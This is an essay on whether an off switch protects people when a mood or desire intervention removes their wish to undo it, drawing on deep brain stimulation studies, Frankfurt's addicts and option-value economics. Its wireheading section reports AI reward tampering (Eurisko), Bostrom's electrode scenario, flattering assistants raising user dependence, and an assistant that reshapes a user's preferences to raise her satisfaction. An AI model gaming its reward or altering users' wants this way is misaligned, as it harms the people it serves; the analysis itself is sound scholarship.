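# Reversibility when an intervention removes the wish to undo it

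## Why reversibility is asked of changes to mood and desire

A change to a person's mood or desires is reversible, in the ordinary sense, if someone can stop it and the person then returns to roughly their earlier state. Patients, doctors and ethicists count this in a treatment's favour because a mistake that can be undone does less harm than one that lasts. But people decide whether to undo a change partly by how they feel and what they want, and an intervention on mood or desire alters both. A person may therefore never switch off an intervention that can be switched off, either because it does them good or because it has removed their wish to stop it.

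Suppose a woman named Ruth uses an AI system whose task is to improve her wellbeing. She is not ill, but she has felt flat since her father died in the autumn. The system offers her a small device that lifts mood by stimulating the brain, and describes it accurately. The device has a working off switch, and if Ruth presses it, the effect fades within a day or so. She agrees to use it. A year later she is cheerful. She has also let two old friendships lapse and dropped the evening degree she was halfway through, and neither loss bothers her. She knows where the switch is but has never wanted to press it.

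Nothing in this story settles whether Ruth is better off, since she might leave the switch unpressed either way. Perhaps she is like someone whose toothache has gone and who understandably does not want it back. Or perhaps the Ruth of last autumn would be dismayed about the friendships and the degree, and the device has dulled the part of her that would have minded.

### What the switch is for

*No going back?* (Pugh, 2019) makes a careful argument for why reversibility matters in psychiatric neurosurgery. It asks whether being able to turn off deep brain stimulation is a reason to prefer it to lesioning. Deep brain stimulation sends current through electrodes implanted in the brain, while lesioning, the older method, permanently destroys a small area of tissue. At the time, no published study had compared the two in psychiatric patients.

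In *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery*, Pugh finds that reversibility has mixed effects on wellbeing. A temporary harm is better than a permanent one, but a permanent cure is also better than one that lasts only while a device runs and is maintained. The stronger reasons for reversibility concern autonomy. Unlike a patient with a lesion, a patient with a stimulator can revisit her decision. If she accepted the risk of a side effect but realizes when it occurs that she would have refused had she known it was coming, she can switch the device off. She can also learn what the treated state is like without committing herself to it. This matters most for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that a person cannot know beforehand and that changes what she values, because she has little basis for consenting to it in advance. These benefits depend on control as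 well as impermanence, and Pugh gives the example of a cold, which is temporary but does not end when the sufferer chooses.

A switch lets people correct errors, withdraw consent and learn by trying. This assumes that the person holding it notices how she is doing, compares that with a standard the treatment has not changed, and cares enough to act if she judges that she is doing badly. A shop that takes back coats can rely on this, because a coat that pinches at the shoulders doesn't change its owner's idea of a good fit. Ruth's device may change the standard by which she judges how she is doing.

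Last autumn Ruth would have refused to trade two friends for a better mood. If the device has caused that side effect and also removed her objection to it, she has no preference left that would lead her to undo it. Learning by trying has a similar problem, because Ruth finds out what the treated state is like but judges it by the standards she has while treated. Pugh recognizes that a transformative experience can change the values on which autonomous decisions rest and counts this as a reason to want reversibility, but it is equally a reason to doubt that reversibility will be enough.

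People's standards shift even without a device. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews extensive research on how preferences form and change. After people choose something, they often value it more and the rejected option less, chiefly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. Hunger and arousal change what people find desirable, and past investment makes them persist with failing courses of action. Accepting the device would by itself probably have made Ruth favour it a little more. A device that lifts mood adds further pressure to keep it, because it acts on the feelings she consults every time she asks herself whether to do so.

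### Wireheading, and why a happiness objective leads towards it

The extreme version of Ruth's device is wireheading, which means producing pleasure or satisfaction signals directly, without the things that normally cause them. The word comes from Larry Niven's 1969 science fiction, and the idea from experiments on rats by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s. They implanted an electrode in a brain region involved in reward and let the rat give itself a small shock by pressing a lever, so the rat could end the stimulation at any time by not pressing. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes animals that pressed without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and lost all interest in food, water, sex and sleep, which led to an early death.

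AI researchers also use "wireheading" for a machine's interference with its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as an agent manipulating how its reward is measured instead of pursuing what the reward was meant to encourage. An early case was Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat wrote in the late 1970s that could rewrite its own rules. Yampolskiy recounts that it came to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night. A machine tampering with its own score is a different problem from a person with an electrode in the brain, but it can lead to it. If the machine's score is people's reported happiness, one way to raise it is to wirehead them.

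Reversibility is asked of changes to mood and desire because a system can satisfy people either by changing the world to match their wants or by changing their wants to match the world. Yampolskiy points out that unless something outside the system validates the values, the two routes are equally good by the system's measure. People strongly prefer that it change the world, but a system could modify that preference too.

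The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration in 2014. As the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies summarises it, a superintelligent system with the final goal "make us happy" could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of human brains and leave them running. The system might understand that its designers had meant something else, but it would still pursue happiness as specified and treat their intentions only as a means to that goal. Critics such as Richard Loosemore reply that this assumes a style of AI design that nobody has to follow. The reply has some force, since today's chat assistants handle the ordinary meaning of "cheer me up" without difficulty.

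A milder drift can occur without such literalness. Developers train assistants partly on the judgements of human raters, who decide on the spot which of two answers is better. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this rewards whatever pleases in the moment, because approval is plentiful and immediate, while the outcomes that matter for a life, such as regret or progress towards a goal, arrive late and are hard to record. They cite work in which flattering models lowered users' intentions to act for the good of others and raised their dependence on the system. That evidence concerns conversation and doesn't show what a mood device would do, but it does show that a system can use words alone to please people without serving them.

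Rewarding an AI system for a person's longer-term satisfaction does not obviously stop it from changing what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) imagines Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant was trained to increase her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health does this better than continually encouraging better habits. Alice goes on eating badly, but she ends up sincerely content and approves of the influence. When she made the request, she might have found this outcome horrifying. The system has not intervened directly in her brain, and Alice could ask for healthy meals again tomorrow, but she no longer sees a reason to. Other training objectives err in the opposite direction and hold a person's preferences fixed, which the paper calls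 reward lock-in.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that where an AI system can alter people's preferences, the fact that they buy or keep using it does not independently show that it is good for them. It also proposes that the greater this influence is, the stronger the requirements should be for reflective endorsement, independent measures of wellbeing, and reversibility, among other things. These requirements are sensible, but reversibility is an odd one to include because it is meant to protect people against altered preferences, yet it works only if their preferences lead them to use it.

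### The unwilling addict and the willing addict

Ruth's lack of any wish to press the switch reflects her attitude to her own desires, and Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on freedom of the will provided terms for such attitudes. Teaching notes from Pomona College summarize his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and it becomes a second-order volition when the person wants that first-order desire to be their will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a therapist who wants to feel a craving for narcotics to understand a patient, but has no wish to act on it.

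Frankfurt compares people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he sides with the wish to refrain. He hates the addiction and tries everything to resist it, but fails each time. The willing addict has the same craving and is "altogether delighted with his condition". McConnell's *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* quotes Frankfurt as adding that if the addiction weakened, this man "would do whatever he could to reinstate it". A third figure, whom Frankfurt calls the wanton, has cravings but no view about which of his desires should move him to act.

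If each of the three addicts had Ruth's switch, which turns off the craving itself, the unwilling addict would press it at once, because he already wants to be rid of the craving. The wanton might or might not press it, depending on which impulse was strongest at the time. The willing addict would leave it alone, and if someone else pressed it, he would look for a way to turn the craving back on. The safeguard therefore works well for someone who already objects to his condition, but does least for someone who has stopped objecting.

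Frankfurt says that the willing addict takes the drug freely, since he acts on the desire he wants to act on. But his will is not free, because he would have the craving whatever he thought of it. Scanlon says the desire that moves the addict is the one he wants only by coincidence. Ruth may be in a worse position. If the device makes her approve of it, the match between what she feels and what she wants to feel is not a coincidence, and it would hold whether or not the device was good for her.

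Philosophers have raised this objection against Frankfurt himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the drug caused the addict's second-order willingness by impairing the way he evaluates his own desires. Frankfurt's theory seems to imply that he still acts of his own free will, because it depends only on how his desires fit together, not on how they came to fit. Appealing to a third-order desire does not help much, since a person can be as estranged from a second-order desire as from a craving, and whatever altered the second order could presumably alter the third. The safeguard requires that Ruth's keeping the device on be evidence that it does her good. One can deny that it is evidence and still accept Frankfurt's view about responsibility and hold her answerable for keeping the device on.

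Real addiction is less clear-cut than either figure. McConnell cites interviews in which one person loved using and disliked only what came with it, and another called two years on heroin among the best of their life. He suggests that some people trying to recover may care about being high at certain times and completely reject it at others. This makes it harder to design a safeguard, because a person's answer may depend on when they are asked.

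### Baseline and endorsement

Reversing an intervention is meant to return a person to baseline, their state of mood and desire without the intervention. Baseline can mean their state before the intervention or the state they would be in now without it. Ruth was grieving before she had the device. Without it, a year later, she would probably have been grieving less, might have finished the degree, and would have changed in ways nobody can reconstruct. Pressing the switch could not return her to last autumn or give her the year she would otherwise have had. People also don't always judge better at baseline. Low mood distorts judgement too, and someone who refuses every pleasure because nothing seems worth doing is not obviously seeing more clearly than Ruth.

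Endorsement is approval of a change by a person who understands it and is able to reject it. Not objecting is much weaker, since even a wanton can do that. The ability to reject is the demanding part of the definition, and it takes more than a switch within reach. It cannot require judgement free of all outside influence, since no one has that. Parents and schools shape desires on purpose, and most people think they should. A workable test is whether the person would have stopped approving if the change had been bad for them. The unwilling addict's attitudes pass because he does object, while the willing addict's fail if the drug would keep him delighted however much it harmed him. Ruth's story doesn't include enough detail to settle whether hers pass.

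Several existing practices might protect her, and they differ in which version of Ruth decides. A cooling-off period, a fixed time in which a buyer may cancel without giving a reason, lets Ruth decide soon after she accepts. A trial period lets her decide at the end of a limited first use, after the device has influenced her for some weeks or months. Renewed consent after a return to baseline has her stop, wait until the effects have faded, and then decide whether to resume. A Ulysses contract, named after the sailor whose crew tied him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, lets Ruth bind her later self, expecting that self to want something else. A psychiatric advance directive is similar. A patient writes down, while well, which treatments they want or refuse in a later crisis, and some kinds of directive remain binding even if the patient objects during the crisis.

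## The ability to undo a change and the motive to undo it

Most of these practices depend on Ruth being able to go back and, when the decision is hers, wanting to. Pugh explains in detail what being able to go back means for deep brain stimulation, and most of his analysis applies to Ruth's device. He says much less about whether a patient who would be better off going back will want to.

### Permanence, control and degree

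Pugh begins by defining a permanent change as one after which the earlier state cannot be restored. On this definition, a change is either permanent or not. He sets aside the fact that a patient who has had a treatment will always have had it. The useful question is whether the treatment's continuing effects can still change.

Effects that are not permanent are reversible in a weak sense, which Pugh calls reversibility *simpliciter*. Full-blooded reversibility also requires the person to have some control over whether and when they are in the earlier or the changed state. For instance, implanting electrodes damages a little tissue, and some of the resulting effects usually fade soon after the operation. These effects are reversible only in the weak sense, because the patient can do nothing to make them fade sooner. Effects that depend on the current are also reversible in the full-blooded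 sense, because the patient can end them by turning it off.

Pugh treats the reversibility of a whole procedure as a matter of degree, which depends on how many of its effects are reversible and how much those effects matter. In *Should DBS for Psychiatric Disorders be Considered a Form of Psychosurgery?*, Stahl, Cabrera and Gibb (2017) argue that it should be, and warn against calling it reversible because merely inserting the electrodes can cause irreparable damage. Pugh accepts that it can, but denies that much follows. Minor surgery leaves a permanent scar and an amputation permanently removes a limb, but nobody considers the two equally serious. He argues that the critics would have to show that the lasting effects of stimulation matter about as much as those of destroying tissue on purpose, and that they have not done so.

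In 2016 Jennifer Mundale raised a different doubt, that there is too little long-term evidence to know whether stimulation is reversible over many years. Pugh largely concedes this but defends a narrower claim, that many effects of stimulation, good and bad, depend on the current in the short term. The evidence for this in movement disorders is strong.

The third objection comes from patients who continued to benefit after their stimulation was turned off. Ruge, Cif and colleagues (2011), in *Shaping reversibility?*, studied ten people who had received stimulation for at least four and a half years for an inherited form of dystonia, a disorder in which muscles contract involuntarily and twist the body. When the researchers turned the stimulation off for two days, the patients' average condition did not change, though individuals varied a good deal. The researchers suggested that years of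 stimulation had reorganised the brain's motor system.

Other cases last much longer. *Longterm Improvement After Cessation of Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation in Acquired Dystonia* (Wolf, Blahak and colleagues, 2021) describes a man whose stimulator's battery was found at a routine check, more than six years after implantation, to have been flat for five weeks. His symptoms had not returned, so his doctors left the battery alone. Two and a half years later he had improved further. He worsened slightly about four years after the battery failed, and then had it replaced.

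These patients are not typical. Wolf and colleagues note that symptoms can return rapidly when stimulation stops in the first few years. In *Secondary Worsening Following DYT1 Dystonia Deep Brain Stimulation*, a study of patients whose early benefit had faded, every patient got worse immediately when stimulation stopped. In *Longterm deep brain stimulation withdrawal*, Ruge, Cif and colleagues (2014) found large shifts in the excitability of motor circuits even in people who seemed well without stimulation, and warned that their symptoms might come back.

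Pugh replies that lasting effects of this kind take years to form. An earlier study of patients treated for only six months found no such lasting effects. Patients therefore have plenty of time to get used to the effects, or to stop treatment, before anything becomes permanent, and they wanted the effect in question.

This is a good answer for a twisted foot, because the patient can see his foot and the treatment presumably doesn't change his opinion of it. With a device that acts on mood, the patient may lose the wish to stop by getting used to the effects. If years of stimulation reorganised mood circuits, as they may reorganise motor ones, Ruth would lose the ability to return to her earlier state during the same years in which her standards were shifting in the device's favour. The evidence for lasting psychiatric effects is still slight, and Pugh describes it only as emerging.

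### Five conditions

Full-blooded reversibility depends on what a person can do. Patients often share this ability with clinicians, who set the limits within which patients can adjust their own stimulators (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018, *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*). But a patient with complete control still meets Pugh's definition even if she would never use that control, whatever the device did to her. A definition that excludes her needs five conditions.

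1. Some action would stop the change and bring back something close to baseline. The man with the flat battery did not meet this condition for about four years, happily for him.
2. The person can take that action. If only a clinic can switch off Ruth's device, the clinic has the control.
3. The person knows that they can. A switch is no use to Ruth if she wrongly believes that pressing it will injure her.
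4. The person can bear the cost of stopping, whether that is a fee, a job that depends on the changed state, or the misery of withdrawal.
5. If the change were bad for them, the person would, in the changed state, want to reverse it strongly enough to act.

The first four conditions make up the ability to undo a change, and the fifth is the motive to undo it. An intervention that weakens either the ability or the motive is self-entrenching.

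The fifth condition, like the earlier test of endorsement, concerns how Ruth would respond if the device harmed her, so she can meet it without wanting to press the switch now. While the device is harmless, she will leave it on whether or not she meets the condition, just as a smoke alarm stays quiet when there is no fire, whether or not its battery is dead.

The word "bad" needs a standard, and a workable one is a list of losses that almost any view of a good life would recognise, such as failing health, isolation, or no longer being able to think clearly or carry out one's own plans. Using Ruth's values in her changed state would leave the condition nearly empty, because the device may have shaped what she regards as bad. If the standard were everything she valued last autumn, anyone who has grown out of something would count as harmed. People will disagree about what belongs on the list.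 The unfinished degree may be a borderline case, since plenty of people give up evening degrees for good reasons.

A change can also remove the motive to escape some harms but not others. Ruth's device dulls sorrow but not headaches, so she might switch it off within the hour if it gave her migraines, but never if it led her to lose a friend. The most worrying harms are therefore the ones she would notice only through the feelings the device alters.

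### How the motive is lost

There are at least six ways for the motive to go, and a real case may combine several of them.

| What is lost or gained | What happens to the person | Why Ruth might say she keeps the device on |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The state feels good, so nothing prompts a review | "I'm happy. Why go looking for problems?" |
| Craving | The pull of the state is stronger than the wish to leave it | "I ought to stop. Maybe next month." |
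| Indifference | The losses are plain to see but no longer hurt | "Yes, I lost two friends. It doesn't bother me." |
| Changed values | The person now ranks things differently | "Those friendships were holding me back." |
| Lost insight | The person cannot tell that anything has gone wrong | "I haven't changed at all." |
| Forgetting baseline | The earlier state is forgotten or misremembered | "I was miserable every day before this." |

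Satisfaction is the most innocent of these. Few people question a good mood, and the motive to undo the change may only be dormant, so that a blunt remark from a sister would revive it. Craving differs from the others because the person may still want to stop but be overpowered by the craving, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict is. The fifth condition therefore requires a want strong enough to act on.

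Indifference and changed values are easy to confuse from the outside. An indifferent Ruth agrees with her old friends about the facts but doesn't care, while a Ruth whose values have changed disagrees with them and can give reasons, which makes her easier to argue with and perhaps harder to doubt. Lost insight raises a separate legal and medical problem. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish interventions that affect whether a patient has the capacity to decide from those that affect which option the patient picks. Serious loss of insight may remove capacity. Ruth could lose her motive to undo the change in most of the other ways and still pass any test of capacity a doctor gave her.

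The distinctions matter because a remedy for one kind of loss may be useless for another. A diary from last autumn could help Ruth if she has forgotten what that time was like, but if she is indifferent, she will agree that the diary is accurate and still have no wish to undo the change.

### Lobotomies, implanted values and better habits

Lobotomy is the obvious historical example of an operation that might remove the wish to undo it. Stahl and colleagues quote a list of its common early side effects that includes apathy, confusion and poor attention, and they cite an estimate of more than 60,000 psychosurgical operations between 1936 and 1956. Lobotomy fails the first condition, the ability to undo the change, because the damage is permanent. But even if it had an off switch, a patient too apathetic to care about his work or family would probably not use it, and this would not show that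 he approved of the operation. The list of side effects doesn't show how many real patients were indifferent to the operation itself.

Philosophers have invented purer cases. Alfred Mele calls a value unsheddable over some period if the person can neither get rid of it nor weaken it much in that time. Miller's *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History* builds on this idea with the case of Jason, a young man who has devoted his life to charity. Overnight, neuroscientists implant new values in his brain and erase any old ones that conflict with them. Jason wakes up believing the world would be better without the weak. He remembers how much he used to care about them and supposes he has finally seen the truth. For a year, he will think of no reason that seems good enough to change his mind, because every value he could use to judge his new outlook supports it.

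If Jason had a free switch that restored his old values, and knew about it, he would meet the first four conditions but would not use it. His case also shows that the fifth condition has to ask what the person would want if the change *were* bad, whether or not they would judge it so. If the condition asked only whether they would reverse the change on judging it to be bad, Jason would meet it, since Miller stipulates that he would give up his new outlook if he ever saw sufficient reason to, even though the neuroscientists have made sure that he never will.

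In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) uses such cases to argue that people are not responsible for acting on values that manipulators have suddenly installed, without their consent, in place of opposite values they had formed themselves. This contradicts Frankfurt's view, but the point here does not depend on who is right. Mele's argument would not excuse Ruth, because she consented to the device, and her consent does not preserve her motive to undo the change.

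Mele also imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as a complete agent with beliefs and values, any of which she can shed. Mele thinks nothing prevents her from holding those values autonomously. Athena has no history and so no earlier state to return to, but unlike Jason, she could drop a value that was hurting her.

People who choose a change and are then glad of it pose a harder challenge to the fifth condition. In *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?*, Varelius (2019) imagines Kelly, who uses brain technology to become more creative, quicker and more cheerful. The procedure also changes her personality in ways she did not foresee, and causes her to approve of the result. Her spouse Larry thinks her approval doesn't count because the procedure caused it. Karsten Witt made a similar objection about a patient changed by treatment, arguing that the patient's approval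 was not his own because it came from the intervention rather than his deliberation.

Varelius answers that Larry himself had changed some years earlier, when he gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga and started sleeping eight hours a night. Within months he too was more creative, quicker and more cheerful, with a personality he had not expected and accepted without reservation. Those changes also came through his biology, not through reasoning, and most people would call his acceptance autonomous. Varelius concludes that Kelly's can be autonomous as well. He adds that the gradual pace of Larry's change need not have given him more control, because slow changes can be harder to notice than sudden ones. If he is right, Ruth might be least likely to question a device that raised her mood in small steps, even though that sounds like the cautious approach.

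The argument shows that approval with a physical cause can be autonomous, but not that the approval is good evidence that the change was good. Larry's approval is better evidence than Kelly's, because he has to choose his regime again each morning and would probably stop if the jogging wrecked his knees. Kelly went through one undemanding procedure and has not had to reconsider it since. Varelius allows that Larry might get his old self back by resuming his old habits. He treats this as beside the point because his question is how directly each change came about, but it matters a great deal for the motive to undo the change.

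Some values that people cannot shed are admirable. De Marco (2021), in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, retells Mele's story of Pat, who felt guilty about being a mediocre father and worked for years to do better. He now cares so much about being a good parent that he could not quickly stop. Miller has a similar character who values helping people so firmly that no amount of reflection would change her, and he thinks such people are fairly common. If Pat's devotion were ruining his health, he might well see it and still not want to care less about his children. Under the fifth condition as written, Pat's self-improvement was self-entrenching. This is no criticism of him, but it means that his contentment with his values is weak evidence that they are good for him, and the case for them has to rest on other things, such as how his family is doing.

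Learning to read is even less reversible, since a literate adult cannot choose to see a page as meaningless marks again. People don't regard this as a reason not to teach children to read. Literate people can still notice most harms that literacy might cause, such as eyestrain, and they have more ways to find out about harms in general. Literacy therefore does well on the fifth condition, though not on the first.

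### Whether the rule would forbid cures

If a regulator made the fifth condition a rule, allowing an intervention on mood or desire only if the motive to undo it survived, a critic could object that the rule forbids every successful cure, because someone who recovers from depression does not want the depression back. Pugh himself observes that psychiatric treatment may aim to alter the patient's evaluative stance, and for some patients losing the old outlook is the goal.

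Much of this objection misreads the condition, which requires that a recovered patient would want to stop the treatment if it were harming him, not that he would want his depression back. Many recovered patients would meet it easily. If his tablets left him numb towards his children, a patient might well notice and ask his doctor for something else. Depression itself often weakens the motive to undo a treatment, since a person who thinks nothing is worth doing may not seek help for anything, and curing him can restore that motive.

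Illness can also leave a person with a wish to undo a treatment that is helping. Pugh and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient, Betty, who agrees to brain stimulation for severe anorexia and begins to eat better. She then becomes reluctant to continue because she embraces the anorexia as part of who she is. Her wish to go back has survived the treatment, but it is no better a safeguard than no wish at all, because she might have it whether the stimulation was helping or harming her.

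Some cures would still fail the test. Suppose Betty's treatment had worked so well that she no longer valued thinness and could not imagine wanting it again. If it had also flattened her feelings for other people and she no longer minded, she would have lost the motive to undo that harm, but refusing her the treatment might have let her starve. The best answer to the critic is to treat the rule as a limit on what counts as evidence, not as a prohibition. If a treatment removes the motive to undo it, doctors may not count the off switch as a safeguard or the patient's later contentment as proof that they were right. They then have to justify the treatment by how badly off she was before, what she asked for while she could judge, and how her health and relationships fare afterwards. For someone in danger of dying of anorexia, those grounds could justify even a permanent change. Ruth was flat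 and grieving, so the case for her device is much weaker without the safeguard.

This answer depends on being able to tell an illness from a state that someone else would like to change, and doctors have got that wrong. Stahl and colleagues report that in 1970 a research programme at Tulane University implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old man to try to treat his homosexuality. Its researchers defended their experiments as a last resort for the hopelessly ill. If the stimulation had changed him as they intended and left him pleased about it, that would not have been evidence that he had been ill.

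## The value of keeping the option to go back

Ruth's off switch protects her only if she would press it when the device was harming her. Economists can calculate how much the switch is worth when she might not press it. They developed the method in the 1970s for decisions about wild land, where the person choosing does not usually change.

A government that leaves a valley undeveloped this year can still develop it next year, when people may know more about what lives there, but if it develops the valley now, it cannot get the valley back. Analysts used to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and approve a project if the total was positive. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a closely related argument, showed that this method leaves out a benefit of waiting. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit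 quasi-option value because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity related to risk aversion.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, illustrated the value of keeping a choice open with a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major corn viruses, so breeders might use it to develop a cheaper crop. A farmer who replaced it with a modern hybrid would have destroyed it. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits of developing the land at about $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at under $0.8 billion. Keeping the choice open was still worth $328 million, because preserving the plant might turn out to be worth more than developing the land.

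### The formula and what it assumes

Suppose a person can adopt a change in the first of two periods or wait until the second. Let X be what the change will bring her in the second period, compared with going without it. She does not know X yet.

If she waits and learns X, she will adopt the change when X is positive and refuse it when X is negative. On average she gets E[max(X, 0)], where E means the average over everything that might happen. If she waits and learns nothing, she has to make one choice to cover every case, and the best she can do is max(E[X], 0). The difference is what learning is worth to someone who has waited:

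Quasi-option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

Quasi-option value is the value of learning more, provided one has not yet made an irreversible choice. It is never negative, since a person who learns something can always ignore it. Someone who has already made the irreversible choice gains nothing by learning more, because she cannot act on it. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguishes this conditional value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

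The formula requires the person to learn something before the second period and still be able to choose then. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn as the features that matter. The term max(X, 0) also assumes that the person will later pick whichever alternative is better by the values she used to define X. This assumption needs no mention when the decision is about a forest or a dam, because a ministry that builds a dam can usually still see that it is leaking. It may fail for Ruth, because she may lose her ability to care about her friends.

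### What an off switch is worth

Suppose an intervention brings a gain of 1 in the first period and, with equal chance, a gain of 10 or a loss of 10 in the second. These numbers reflect the values the person holds before she adopts it. Whether or not she adopts it in the first period, she will learn if the later outcome is a gain or a loss before the second period begins.

| Choice | Total if it turns out well | Total if it turns out badly | Average |
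|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, with no way back | 11 | −9 | 1 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Adopt, with a reliable return | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Adopt, reversing a bad change with probability q | 11 | 1 − 10(1 − q) | 1 + 5q |

Without learning, waiting would be worth nothing because the later gain and loss cancel out, so the quasi-option value here is 5. She should wait if she can't go back, but if she reliably can, she should adopt at once, because she gets the early gain and can still avoid the loss. This is why someone might tell Ruth that she may as well try the device, since she can always switch it off.

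The last row describes someone whose switch works perfectly but who may not press it. The switch adds 5q to the value of adopting, where q is the chance that she reverses a bad change. If q is 0, she might as well have chosen the permanent version. Waiting is better whenever q is below 0.8, which is hard to reach because reversing a bad change takes several steps. Suppose Ruth has a nine in ten chance of noticing the harm, the same chance of minding it if she notices, and the same chance of acting if she minds. Then q is about 0.73, and she should wait.

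In general, adopting now is better when the immediate gain is larger than the chance of a bad outcome times the size of the loss times the chance of failing to reverse it. The possible later gain is not part of this comparison, because someone who waits can collect it too. So if a seller promises Ruth a wonderful second year, that is no reason for her to adopt now rather than wait.

If the loss were 100 instead of 10, q would have to be at least 0.98. If the loss stayed at 10 but its chance were only one in ten, adopting would be as good as waiting even with no switch. A very ill patient has a much larger immediate gain, and if that gain were 6, she should adopt at once even if the change were permanent. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher had allowed for such cases from the start. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and one then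 weighs them against the costs as usual.

A person might also reverse a change that was doing her good, as Betty may have done when she embraced her anorexia again. If she reverses a bad change with probability q and a good one with probability r, adopting the change is worth 1 + 5(q − r). If she is equally likely to reverse either, the option to go back adds nothing, however often she uses it.

Business economists use a slightly different measure. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that firms usually cannot recover what they invest but can put off investing until they know more. In their 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Pindyck defined the value of the option to wait as the best result when one can decide later minus the best result when one must decide now or never. In the example, someone who had to decide now or never would adopt the permanent change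 and get 1, while someone who could wait would get 5, so the option is worth 4.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures were equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, built on a correction by Mensink and Requate to show how they differ. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth once one has postponed, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is what postponing is worth after subtracting what one could have had without it. Both lead to the same decision if used properly. One has to compare the quasi-option value of 5 with the gain of 1 from adopting now, whereas the Dixit–Pindyck value of 4 already subtracts that gain. The 4 is also what Ruth would lose if a salesman convinced her that a permanent version was available today only.

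People seem to value waiting to learn. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that participants who expected more information before a later choice took less irreversible positions at the start. The OECD chapter describes a small survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Their answers implied that, to go ahead at once instead of learning more for a year, they would want compensation of over three quarters of what they would pay on average for the improvement. In both studies people could expect to go on caring about the same things, so neither shows whether people allow for a q below 1. Ruth could easily value her switch as though she were certain to use it.

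### When only trying teaches

In the cases so far, the person learns the truth whether or not she adopts the intervention. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where the information comes only from going ahead. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to be worth extracting.

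If Ruth can learn only by using the device, waiting is worth nothing in the example, because next year she will face the same even odds. Adopting is worth 1 + 5q, which is positive for every value of q, so waiting is no longer the better choice, even though she is no more likely to press the switch. The value of q would still matter if the first period brought a loss of 1 instead of a gain, perhaps because the device takes surgery to fit. Trying it would then be worth −1 + 5q, and she should refuse it if q were below 0.2.

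Most real cases lie in between. If k is the chance that she will learn the truth by waiting, waiting is worth 5k and beats adopting when k exceeds q by more than 0.2. A better way of learning in advance or a weaker motive to undo the change can make waiting the better choice.

For a mood device, k may be fairly high. Fisher and Hanemann argue that environmental decisions mostly involve independent learning, since botanists can study a forest's plants without anyone felling the forest. Ruth could similarly learn from other people's experience with the device. If researchers followed several hundred users for two years and recorded whether they kept their friends and finished their courses, Ruth could learn a good deal while still judging the device by her original values. She would learn less from the users' own satisfaction, because the device may have produced it regardless of its other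 effects. She would not learn from the research what the treated state feels like, which she may need to experience to know, and the research would be less useful if people responded to the device very differently from one another.

How much trying it takes to learn something also matters. The economist Myrick Freeman assumed that any development would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the best policy depends on how quickly information accumulates. Ruth could learn from a week on a low setting whether the device gives her migraines, but not whether she will let a friendship lapse, which took most of a year. If the device dulls her concern a little more each month, q will be highest when she has learned least.

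Drilling also doesn't change how an oil company values oil, whereas a trial would change the standards by which Ruth judged it.

### Whose values set the price

Every number in the example is based on Ruth's original values. Someone could object that the later Ruth has to live with the outcome, so the numbers should be based on her values instead.

Economists studied a version of this problem well before they developed the concept of quasi-option value. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans his spending over many years and may revise the plan at any time. If the weight he gives to future pleasures falls at a constant rate the further off they are, then in 1957 he will divide his money between 1957 and 1958 as he planned to in 1956. If he gives extra weight to whatever is closest, he will spend more in 1957 than he planned,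 even though his circumstances are as he expected.

Strotz thought such a person could respond in two ways. He could bind himself in advance, as Strotz did by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though this cost him interest. Or he could practise "consistent planning", choosing the best plan among those he will actually follow. Ruth needs to think about her switch in the second way. The plan "adopt, and switch it off if it goes badly" is worth 6 on paper, but if q is 0.3, she can't count on following it. Adopting is then worth 2.5, half as much as waiting.

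Strotz thought that people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will pay to keep their choices open. This gives the option to go back a different purpose, since a person may later want something they did not foresee. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies a similar idea to conservation, showing that uncertainty about what people will prefer in future can be a strong reason to preserve things for them.

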